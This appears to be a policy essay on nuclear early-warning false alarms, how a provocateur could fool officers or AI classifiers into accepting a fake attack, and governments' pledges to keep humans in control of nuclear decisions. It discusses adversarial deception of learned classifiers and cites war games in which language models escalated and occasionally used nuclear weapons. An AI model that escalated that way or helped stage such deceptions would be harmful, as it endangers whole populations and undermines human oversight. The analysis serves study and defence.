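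Petrov's reasoning about five missiles can become predictable in a similar way. Suppose officers believe that only 1 in 1,000 attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, while half of all false alarms show five or fewer. A count that low then has a likelihood ratio of 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002, which divides the odds of an attack by 500. If an enemy learns about this test and plans to start half of its attacks that way, the ratio rises to 1 and the count no longer helps officers distinguish an attack from a false alarm. They would still reject false alarms as successfully as before, so their peacetime record would not show that the test had stopped working.

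An enemy who opened with five missiles, expecting commanders to dismiss so small an attack as a false alarm, would take a risk. Five missiles could not destroy a large nuclear force, and commanders would have reason to take the attack seriously as soon as more appeared. The first few would have to achieve something useful before then, such as destroying a command post or blinding the radars, which Russian planners feared in 1995. The delay in responding would do the most damage to a government that relied on launch on warning.

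Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that followed stray data like those of June 1980. They worried that officers searching for the source of the error might undermine the whole warning system. An enemy who knew about a series of false alarms could time an attack to follow it, though the senators did not suggest that an enemy had planted the data.

The events of 1980 only partly answer their question. Forden writes that many officers took the June alarm less seriously than the one in November. They may have become used to false alarms, but the random numbers on the June displays were also less convincing than a simulated attack. Even so, bomber crews started their engines again on 6 June, as their instructions required. A fixed rule like this protects against the effects of repeated false alarms, at least for a reversible step, but it also lets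 anyone who can produce a warning trigger that step.

The repairs dealt mainly with false alarms. In a Department of Defense memorandum to Carter after the June alarms, Brown wrote that the command centres now had special voice circuits, always open, on which officers could quickly identify false displays. This would shorten the confusion that worried the senators. But if officers used the circuits only to dismiss errors, they might come to expect an error with every call. Brown also wanted as little publicity as possible for the repairs, and one of his concerns was how the Soviet Union would perceive the system.

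Of the officers' reasons for rejecting the June alarms, the safest to use again would have been that no sensor had detected anything, because it depended least on what they thought an enemy would do and required them to look at the sensors each time. An officer who rejected a second alarm only because the first had been false would lose the protection of that check.

### Do coded checks escape the problem?

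Software does not get used to an alarm as a person does. A program that reported radar jamming would have treated the last day of the German jamming in 1942 exactly like the first, unless someone had changed it. But people do change programs that keep raising false alarms, so repetition can still affect software through the people who maintain it. After the Moon set off an alarm in 1960, engineers added a filter against its echoes, and Soviet programmers rewrote their software after 1983 to filter out reflections. These repairs were sensible because nature had caused the false alarms. If an enemy had repeatedly caused something similar, engineers might have programmed the software to ignore it.

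A classifier trained on past signals could be misled in the same way. If every mobilisation in its training examples had ended without an attack, it would tend to classify the next one as harmless. It would have learned from Egypt's 23 mobilisations much as an Israeli analyst might have, unless its designers had included other evidence of Egypt's intentions.

Some coded checks depend much more than others on beliefs about an enemy. A minimum missile count relies on the belief that an enemy would start a war with at least that many missiles, but the enemy can choose to launch fewer. The American satellites compared new infrared signals with those of earlier Soviet missiles, which relied on the missiles used in an attack looking like the ones the Soviet Union had tested. Checking that an outgoing warning matches the sensor data does not depend on beliefs about enemy tactics, and neither does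 calculating when a missile on a given path should rise above a radar's horizon. An enemy might still interfere with the sensors or the equipment, but could not defeat these checks just by choosing an unexpected plan.

One advantage of writing a belief down as code, rather than leaving it in an officer's head, is that other people can find it and argue with it. Engineers could record the assumption behind every check, such as the smallest opening attack they think an enemy would launch, and specify who may suspend the check if intelligence suggests the assumption is wrong. A red team could then concentrate on attacks that violate each assumption. The record would have to stay secret, because an enemy could use it to learn which attacks the software was likely to dismiss as false alarms.

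Secrecy would not protect a check indefinitely. An enemy might guess its conditions from public doctrine, or from how the other side had reacted to earlier tests and exercises. Changing the conditions regularly would make them harder to guess, but every change could introduce a new error and would make earlier test results less relevant. Intelligence staff would also have to notice when an enemy had changed its plans, and a competent deceiver would try to hide the change.

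## Which is easier for a provocateur to fool?

The Allies in 1944 and Egypt in 1973 deceived enemies they were about to fight themselves, whereas a provocateur wants other people to fight each other. He has to stage a trigger that someone will believe, at a moment when they are likely to respond, without revealing his role. If his victims find out, they may attack him instead.

### Catalytic war

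A catalytic war is one that a third party provokes between two others. Johnson explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that the name comes from chemistry, because the catalyst is supposed to come through the reaction unharmed. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The idea soon appeared in academic journals, for example in Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962).

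The idea also appeared in fiction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) discusses an imaginary world war that begins with a bomb on Tel Aviv, "origin unknown". The Americans and British threaten Cairo, Cairo bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. The magazine's writer suggested that this might be too easy, since the plot also included misunderstandings and two large countries that were planning a war anyway.

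No catalytic nuclear war has happened. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many people considered the idea unworkable. He argues that it is becoming more plausible because a provocateur might now manipulate information instead of acquiring a nuclear weapon.

One of Johnson's examples is a false 2016 news story claiming that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded with a veiled nuclear threat, writing on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was untrue. But a threat on Twitter is far less serious than a missile launch, and nothing in Johnson's account suggests that whoever wrote the story was trying to start a war.

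Johnson worries most about crises, when leaders who already assume the worst may not investigate carefully. A provocateur could attack two rivals and make each believe the other was responsible. Johnson thinks an attack on early-warning systems would probably be too difficult for less capable groups, although he expects AI to make it easier. His fictional scenarios move quickly from a false report to a military strike. In the real alarms of 1979 to 1995, several people would have had to believe the report before a strike, and they could take reversible steps.

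### When is an attempt worthwhile?

Let *p* be the probability that a false trigger works, *G* the provocateur's gain if it does, *C* the cost of staging it, *q* the probability that someone exposes him, and *L* the penalty he then suffers. If he cares only about averages, he will try when

*p* × *G* > *C* + *q* × *L*

Suppose that the gain is 100, the cost 5, the penalty 40 and the chance of exposure 50%. The right-hand side is then 5 + 20, or 25, so he needs a chance of success above 25%. The probabilities in this table are also invented:

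| What he has to fool | Chance of success | Average result for him | Does he try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known rule that he can satisfy | 90% | +65 | Yes |
| A rule requiring evidence he cannot forge | 0% | −25 | No |
| An officer in calm times | 5% | −20 | No |
| An officer in a crisis | 60% | +35 | Yes |

A coded check is the easiest target if the provocateur knows its conditions and can meet them, and otherwise the hardest. Officers fall in between, and how easily he can fool them depends on whether he tries during calm or crisis. A large gap between the two is plausible, since a dispatcher's remark made a similar difference to the police officers in Taylor's experiment.

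If crises take up a tenth of the time, a provocateur who struck at random would fool the officer 10.5% of the time, too rarely to be worthwhile. Waiting for a crisis raises his chance to 60%. Waiting does not help him against a fixed rule, unless its designers made it easier to satisfy at higher alert levels.

The provocateur's chance of success also depends on his goal. The 60% is the chance that one officer believes the trigger, but a nuclear launch would require many more people to believe it. A provocateur might settle for an alert that frightens the other side. In June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer could order crews to start their engines without waiting for a conference, and false displays led to that order on both days. A false warning that stayed on the screen for a minute or two therefore had a good chance of producing an engine start. But if an engine start is worth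 only 20 to the provocateur, even certain success would not outweigh his expected losses of 25.

Better investigators can deter a provocateur without any change to the warning system. But if the chance of exposure drops to 10%, he needs only a 9% chance of success to justify the attempt. If the chance of exposure stays at 50% but the penalty rises to 200, his expected losses are 105, and the attempt is not worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed.

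The formula treats a 50% chance of losing 40 and a 0.5% chance of losing 4,000 as the same. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, thought governments would treat them differently. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of extracts, includes Kahn's suggestion that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage. But Kahn also expected some states to become "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". Threats of punishment may not deter such a state, so the warning system would have to recognise the false triggers the state creates.

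### Officers, fixed rules and classifiers

The table below compares four ways to judge a signal, from the provocateur's point of view. A learned classifier is software trained on examples, and a supervised classifier is the same software with an officer who can overrule it.

| | Officer | Fixed rule | Learned classifier | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must he know? | What the officer expects and distrusts | The rule's conditions | Which signals it accepts, though not why | Which signals it accepts, and how the officer checks them |
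| Can he rehearse? | Hardly | Yes, with a copy or an accurate description | Yes, with a copy or perhaps a similar classifier | Only against the software |
| Does one success work everywhere? | No | Yes, wherever the same rule runs | Yes, on identical copies | Only where officers follow the software |
| Does a crisis help? | Yes, a lot | No, if the rule stays the same | No, if the settings stay the same | Yes, through the officer |
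| What corroboration must he forge? | Whatever the officer decides to check | Whatever the rule requires | Whatever data the classifier uses | The classifier's data and anything the officer checks separately |

A known rule is easy to fool mainly because a provocateur can rehearse against it. With a copy of the rule, he can try signals in private until one passes, and his failures cost little and warn nobody. If he had to experiment on the real system, with a 10% chance of success each time, he would need ten attempts on average. At 25 per attempt, that would cost him 250 for a gain of 100. He can't rehearse against a duty officer in private, and each failed attempt may make the officer more suspicious.

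Kahn described a similar problem in arms control. The people who write a treaty have to anticipate every way of cheating years ahead, while a cheater has "the lifetime of the agreement to work out his countermeasures" and can use research that did not exist when the treaty was written. Engineers can change a filter without negotiating with the people who want to defeat it, but by 1984 many changes to NORAD's software were taking up to two years.

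If a provocateur has a 90% chance of fooling the software at one command post, he has the same chance of fooling three posts that all run it. Three officers who each had a 60% chance of believing him would all be fooled only about 22% of the time if they judged independently. Officers who share a crisis and a briefing do not judge independently, so the true figure would be between 22% and 60%. Different software at each post could give some of the same protection. After the second alarm of June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, according to a 2023 post by Podvig for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. NORAD switched because of a fault, but a deceiver who had rehearsed against the first computer could not have relied on fooling the second.

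An officer may check evidence that the provocateur did not know to forge, but may also check too little, as when the air-defence adviser on the Vincennes repeated a false altitude without looking at his own console. An automated rule always requires the same evidence, so a provocateur can find out exactly how much is enough, but he cannot get a false alarm accepted with less.

How much a supervisor helps depends on what evidence he checks. Suppose a rehearsed fake fools the classifier 90% of the time. If the supervisor then accepts the wrong answer 65% of the time, as the students in the 1999 flight simulator did, the provocateur succeeds about 59% of the time. If the supervisor instead checks separate sensor data, and judges it as accurately as the officer in the earlier table, the provocateur succeeds 4.5% of the time in calm periods but 54% in a crisis. Independent evidence would therefore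 help much only if the supervisor could still weigh it calmly.

In June 1980, officers could ask NORAD about the strange numbers on their screens. Podvig points out that if sophisticated AI had produced the assessment, a call might not have settled the matter, because NORAD's staff might not have known how the software reached it.

### What is known about deceiving learned classifiers?

A learned classifier may respond to features that no person would notice or consider relevant. An adversarial example is an input that exploits this, such as a picture that looks ordinary to a person but that the classifier misclassifies.

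Software can also do the rehearsing. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019), researchers at the RAND Corporation, describe pairing a program that generates fakes with one that tries to detect them, so that each improves against the other. This method is best known for producing realistic pictures of people who do not exist. They thought militaries could adapt it to imitate what sensors detect from important targets.

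Software for detecting fakes probably would not help much, because its designers need genuine examples and an enemy can make those hard to collect. Neither the designers nor a provocateur has genuine examples of a nuclear attack, so both would have to guess what one would look like to the sensors. If the designers trained the software on simulations, the provocateur would only have to imitate those simulations, which might be easier than imitating a real attack.

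Armed forces are preparing to deceive each other's classifiers. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that Chinese troops are learning to make an opponent's AI misidentify vehicles, and to feed it false data or overload it with noise. Chinese commanders are also training their teams to notice when their own machines are wrong, which suggests that they expect opponents to do the same. By July 2026, lawyers were discussing what they called machine-to-machine deception. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) treats military deception as generally lawful, with narrow exceptions.

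This is good evidence that armies take the weakness seriously, but it does not show how often the deception works. Disguising a vehicle is also quite different from faking a missile attack. An army can repaint or rearrange its own vehicles, whereas a provocateur has to imitate somebody else's missiles well enough to fool several kinds of sensor.

Much simpler tricks can also still fool people and sensors. Singer (2025), in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*, cites the Ukrainian operation in which small drones hidden in lorries destroyed a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. The drones got close to their targets without anyone recognising the lorries as a threat, so the Ukrainians did not need a false alarm.

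### Would better deception make nuclear war more likely?

Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* argues that AI will not give commanders a complete picture of the battlefield, however many sensors they have. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains his reasons in a review:

1. Some of the data will be unreliable, because of faults or deception. Deciding which data to ignore requires a theory that the data themselves cannot supply.
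2. Many different situations could produce the same readings. More data can rule some of them out, but the computing needed to combine the data grows faster than the available computing power.
3. A country that hides its missiles knows its own systems better than an enemy does, and can test its countermeasures in advance.

Lin adds that the computing problem is this bad only in the worst case, which commanders may rarely face, and that approximate answers take much less computing. Those answers can be badly wrong, however, if the designers' simplifying assumptions are wrong. Geist and Blumenthal think a deceiver could exploit those assumptions, and imagine automated planners, or "fog of war machines", designed to confuse an enemy's sensors and software.

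If Geist is right, mobile missiles and submarines will remain hard to find, and a first strike will be unlikely to destroy them all. He thinks deception could allow nuclear deterrence to hold. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who think a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could tempt a great power to strike first. Deception could also make warning officers harder to provoke, because a government that expects its weapons to survive can wait for better evidence. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, tentatively predicts that the more confident nuclear states are that they could retaliate after an attack, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that speed up escalation.

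But methods that hide real missiles might also help make nonexistent ones seem real. Karadeniz's (2025) review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* describes Geist's idea of creating situations with several reasonable interpretations, none of which an enemy can quickly confirm. This could discourage a planned attack, since the attacker would not know where to aim, but a warning officer facing the same ambiguity might have trouble ruling out an attack. Geist and Blumenthal expected the result to be "a more jittery world", in which states could not easily reassure each other.

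The advantage Geist attributes to hiders applies only partly to provocateurs. A country hiding its submarines knows exactly how they look and sound. A provocateur trying to start a war between two other countries has to make one country's sensors detect what seem to be the other's weapons, and may not know either the sensors or the weapons very well. He also can't be sure beforehand that the deception will work, which should discourage anyone with a lot to lose.

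Karadeniz criticises the book for paying little attention to South Asia and the Middle East and for offering no specific recommendations on crisis management. The limited coverage of South Asia is a serious gap for the study of provocation, because India and Pakistan are one of the pairs that concern Johnson most.

### Could a deceiver have caused the alarms of 1980, 1983 and 1995?

Nobody planned these alarms, so they came at more or less arbitrary moments. A provocateur would have chosen a worse moment. The officers rejected these alarms, but this is weak evidence that they would have rejected a deliberate fake, even one that produced the same signal.

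A deceiver would have needed access to NORAD's equipment or communication lines to produce the false counts of June 1980. Access would have been difficult to get, and investigators could have looked for him among the few people who had it. If he had succeeded, he could have been more convincing than the faulty chip by sending every command post the same believable numbers, which would have removed two of the officers' three reasons for doubt. But he would also have had to forge the satellite and radar data that reached the posts on other lines, so comparing the display with the direct sensor data was the check most likely to stop him.

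Podvig reads Hart and Goldwater's worry about stray data as a fear of what people would now call a cyberattack. He warns that training officers to expect one could seriously affect their judgment. Officers who suspect planted data in every alarm would be harder to provoke, but they might also dismiss an alarm about a real attack.

The 1983 alarm would have been the hardest to stage, if the usual explanation is correct. The satellite's orbit was predictable, but nobody could have arranged the clouds over Montana, and a deceiver would have had to know about a flaw that the system's engineers had missed. Petrov doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles, but that doubt would have offered little protection against someone who could imitate more launches. A second satellite at a different angle would have been a better safeguard, and ground radars better still, because a false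 infrared signal would not have put any missiles above their horizon. But the radars needed about 15 minutes, so the Soviet leadership would have had to be willing to wait.

The 1995 signal would have been the easiest to reproduce, because it came from a real rocket that the radar's computers apparently took for a Trident. But rockets are expensive, and it is hard to hide who launched one from a known site. If the staging cost in the model rises to 30 and exposure is certain, the provocateur needs a chance of success above 70%. He might have had that chance against the radar's software, but probably not against officers who could see that no missiles had left the American missile fields. During a real crisis, that would have reassured the officers less, because the satellites could not rule out an attack from submarines.

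### Secrecy, randomness and evidence that is hard to forge

A military can keep the conditions of a coded check secret, so that a provocateur has to guess them. If he succeeds 90% of the time when he guesses right and never when he guesses wrong, he will try only if he is at least 28% sure of his guess. Even imperfect secrecy can therefore deter him. But a warning system may stay in service for decades, and an employee may sell its secrets or an enemy may steal them. The commanders might not find out, and would keep trusting a check that no longer protected them.

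Choosing tests at random makes rehearsal less useful to a provocateur. Suppose that software has four tests, each needing different evidence, and picks one at random for each alarm. If a provocateur can forge the evidence for only one test, and his forgery passes that test 90% of the time, his overall chance of success is 90% ÷ 4, or 22.5%, which is just too low for him to try. With three tests, his chance would be 30%, which is high enough for him to try.

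Using all four tests every time would stop him completely, but it would also reject more real attacks. If each test wrongly rejects 5% of real attacks, and the tests make independent errors, using all four rejects about 18.5%, while picking one at random still rejects only 5%. Picking a test at random can therefore discourage provocateurs without missing many more attacks. But it is not a safe way to decide whether to launch missiles, because a desperate provocateur might accept a 22.5% chance of starting a nuclear war.

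Officers' judgments vary somewhat unpredictably. Petrov was on duty only by chance, and no provocateur could have planned for his particular knowledge of the software. This inconsistency is a weakness when an alarm is an honest mistake, but it makes a deception harder to rehearse. It may not hinder a provocateur who waits for a crisis, if most officers would believe a false alarm by then.

Requiring evidence that a provocateur cannot forge is the strongest defence, because it works even if he knows the rule. But it is hard to be sure that he can't forge it. The zero in the earlier table is an assumption, and a provocateur who found a way to forge the evidence would know the assumption was wrong before the engineers did. Two sensors that use different physics are a good start, as long as he cannot reach both through the same computer or communication line.

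Some of the best evidence may come from the country that appears to be attacking, since it also wants to avoid a war someone else has staged. Forden and colleagues discussed having the United States send Russia data from its warning satellites over a dedicated line, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated would cost about $5 million over the first five years. They doubted that Russian leaders would believe the data, because a country launching a surprise attack would also claim that nothing was happening. Another option was to put video monitors at both countries' missile fields, so that each could see whether the other had launched. A provocateur would then have to fake the video as well as the warning. The monitors would be fairly cheap, but they would cover only land-based missiles, so a provocateur could still imitate a submarine attack.

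## What have governments promised to keep in human hands?

Several nuclear-armed governments have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but most have promised much less about who will judge whether a warning is real. That judgment comes earlier in the warning chain. It was Petrov's job in 1983, and he had no authority to launch anything.

### National pledges

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made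 the same point.

The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. A country could let software assess every warning without supervision and still keep its word, as long as a person gave the final order. The leaders also called for developing military AI prudently and responsibly, which could apply to warning systems but sets no specific limit on them.

The United States, Britain and France have made a wider pledge. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the United Nations on behalf of all three, they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. Assessing a warning informs such a decision, so the pledge probably covers it. But the three governments did not list the critical actions or say how much involvement is enough. For example, an officer who approves a classifier's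 label without looking at the sensor data is involved in the assessment but has little control over it.

The United States has pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for such actions since at least its Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, and the 2025 statement shows that the Trump administration has kept the policy. American law is narrower than the policy. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The act also mentions validating communications from commanders, but not assessing warnings.

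India made a similar promise about the launch decision on 19 October 2026. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) quotes India's UN delegate saying that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". India has also long promoted de-alerting, which means keeping weapons in a state that prevents a quick launch. De-alerting would improve the assessment of warnings more than the pledge would, because officers would have more time to find an error.

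Russia's position is harder to establish. President Vladimir Putin cited Petrov on 1 October 2026 at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual forum in Russia. According to the Russian news site Life.ru, he said that people cannot match a machine's speed of analysis but have intuition, and can make unobvious decisions that turn out to be the only right ones. He praised human judgment but did not promise to preserve a role for it. His example did, however, concern how a warning is assessed, which the American and Chinese leaders had left out.

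### The United Nations resolution

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which Mexico had proposed. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not autonomously initiate decisions to use the weapons.

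The resolution's demand is broader than a promise about launching. It does not name early warning, but American officials usually count that as part of nuclear command and control. The Assembly also warned that AI could distort the setting in which leaders decide, shorten the time they have and give them misleading assessments. The preamble cites the pledges by the United States and China and by France and Britain, but none by Russia. It urges other governments to make similar declarations.

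The General Assembly vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from a Singapore research school, notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, and that China, India and Pakistan abstained. North Korea and Israel had opposed the draft in committee, where the vote was 115 to 8, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Such resolutions do not bind states, so this one depends on governments that did not support it choosing to cooperate.

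States could oppose the resolution and still support human control. Speaking for the three Western powers, France said that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, then repeated their own pledge. Japan abstained for a similar reason. Perhaps the most useful criticism came from Switzerland, which voted in favour. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate said that the text did not address what is specific about ensuring human control of nuclear weapons, and that it confused ordinary digital faults with weaknesses peculiar to AI. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 support his second point, since they did not involve AI.

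The United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The American delegation feared "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution led to informal talks in Geneva in 2026, which mostly concerned conventional operations. But Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain* (2026) reports that many participants wanted humans to make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

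Later talks produced little that would affect warning systems. In November 2026, countries at a UN conference on autonomous conventional weapons agreed to keep discussing possible rules for up to two more years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). That month, a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, but the Russian technology site CNews reports that the text explicitly excludes military uses.

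The commitments therefore differ mainly in how they treat the steps before a launch decision:

| Commitment | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Assessment of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Covers carrying out the President's decision | Not mentioned |
| United States, Britain and France, 2025 | Covered | Probably covered, as "informing" the decision |
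| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Covered | Probably covered, as part of command and control |
| India, 2026 | Covered | Not covered |

### Deciding from a filtered picture

A president cannot inspect thousands of infrared detections, so he decides from a summary. Before he sees it, software may have discarded some signals, combined others and labelled the rest. If the summary is wrong, even a careful decision can be based on a false alarm.

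Suppose the software in each of two countries reports ten false attacks over several decades. In country A, officers compare each report with the sensor data and stop nine, so one reaches the leader. In country B, officers see only the software's conclusion and confirm 65% of the false reports, the rate at which students followed wrong instructions in the 1999 experiment. On average, 6.5 reach country B's leader.

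In this invented example, if each leader would order a launch in response to 2% of the false reports they receive, the probability of at least one mistaken launch is 2% in country A and about 12% in country B, though both countries would have kept a promise that only a human may decide to launch.

Such a promise also does not stop software from missing a real attack. If the software rejects the warning as a false alarm before anyone sees it, the leader has no decision to make until the warheads land.

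None of the alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 or 1995 would have broken the promise that Biden and Xi made, because no computer had the authority to fire. The important questions on those occasions were whether officers could check the display and whether anyone listened to them. Under his protocol, Petrov was supposed to go by the computer's readout. If the Soviet Union had removed his post and sent the readout straight to the General Staff, people would still have controlled the launch decision.

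In conventional targeting, a formal human decision can mean little. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers in the early part of the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected members of Hamas. Lavender reportedly made errors as much as 10% of the time. People also made the decisions that nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026, but they relied on a false report by an analyst who had used AI.

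A wider promise would be harder to write. Governments cannot promise to keep software out of the assessment of warnings, because satellites have relied on automatic filters for decades. They would have to specify which signals software may discard and what the officers who receive the rest can see. Other governments would also struggle to verify such a promise without inspecting secret code. In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly asked only that nuclear-armed states share information voluntarily and without prejudice to their national security.

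### What the analysts assume about failure

Orlando defends human judgment on the assumption that people tend to fail by hesitating, which may be a good thing in a nuclear crisis. According to RTVI's summary of his 2026 article in *Survival*, he argues that doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable because they give leaders time to communicate and reconsider. He expects software to fail by escalating, and cites war games in which language models escalated suddenly, even in scenarios that began without a conflict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. He would let AI analyse data and improve the reliability of systems, but not decide on a launch.

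The war games are relevant to software that chooses what a country should do, but they provide much less evidence about software that decides whether a bright spot is a missile. Orlando may also be too confident about the effect of fear. A leader who fears nuclear war has a reason to wait, but an officer who fears an incoming missile may hurry. In the earlier experiment, anxious police officers were more likely to shoot people who were surrendering.

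Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists on nuclear deterrence, argued in their 2019 essay *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that faster and stealthier weapons might leave a president too little time to respond. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack, choose among responses set in advance and direct the forces. The name "Dead Hand" comes from a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if the country's leaders were killed, although in most accounts a small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

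The proposal for automatic retaliation depends on software recognising an attack correctly, and nobody can test that software against a real attack. Someone trying to provoke a launch would have to fool only the sensors, not any officers. Automatic retaliation might deter a deliberate attack, but it could not prevent a false alarm. A country that feared losing its chance to retaliate could instead make more of its weapons able to survive a first strike, which would allow people to wait before responding.

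Such a system would be hard to reconcile with the American pledges. Its supporters could reply that a president had made the decision when he approved the responses in advance. Even the narrowest promise, "human control over the decision", leaves open when the human has to decide.

Orlando rejects automated launch decisions but concedes that an attacker's suspicion that retaliation might be automatic could strengthen deterrence, since nobody can guarantee that rivals will obey a ban. However, an attacker could suspect this even if the government had never built such a system, so the added deterrence is a weak reason to risk a mistaken launch.

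The psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin, a specialist on cyber policy, question whether a human decision is safe even when the person has time to think. Their 2020 chapter, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, describes how people's concern for victims fails to grow with the number of victims, and how protecting national security can crowd out concern for foreign civilians. They wrote about human blind spots again in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2026. These failures affect how a leader responds to a warning more than whether the leader believes it. Neither better sensors nor a rule that a person must decide would correct them.

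After reconstructing the events of June 1980, Podvig concluded that having a human in the loop guarantees little, and that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than the technology. Software designed to expect an attack at any minute would have the same weakness as the checklists of 1980. He still thinks it vital to keep people involved. His evidence on procedure is strong, but it comes from a system in which officers could check the numbers against direct sensor data. If AI replaced that data with a single assessment that nobody could trace, the technology would matter more than it did in 1980.

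In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) assumes that people can fail in a crisis because they have too much information to process, and she describes several American efforts to help them. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources. AI could also look for sensor readings that suggest a fault, which might have exposed some of the equipment failures behind earlier alarms.

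Agahi expects software to fail mainly because it lacks political and military context, and she wants it to support human judgment without replacing it. Support and replacement are hard to separate in warning systems. A program that removes a false track supports the officer by giving him less to look at, but it also replaces his judgment of that track. His ability to recover the track and see why the program removed it would matter more than whether officials call the program an aid. A government that pledged only to keep the launch decision in human hands would not have to give him either ability.
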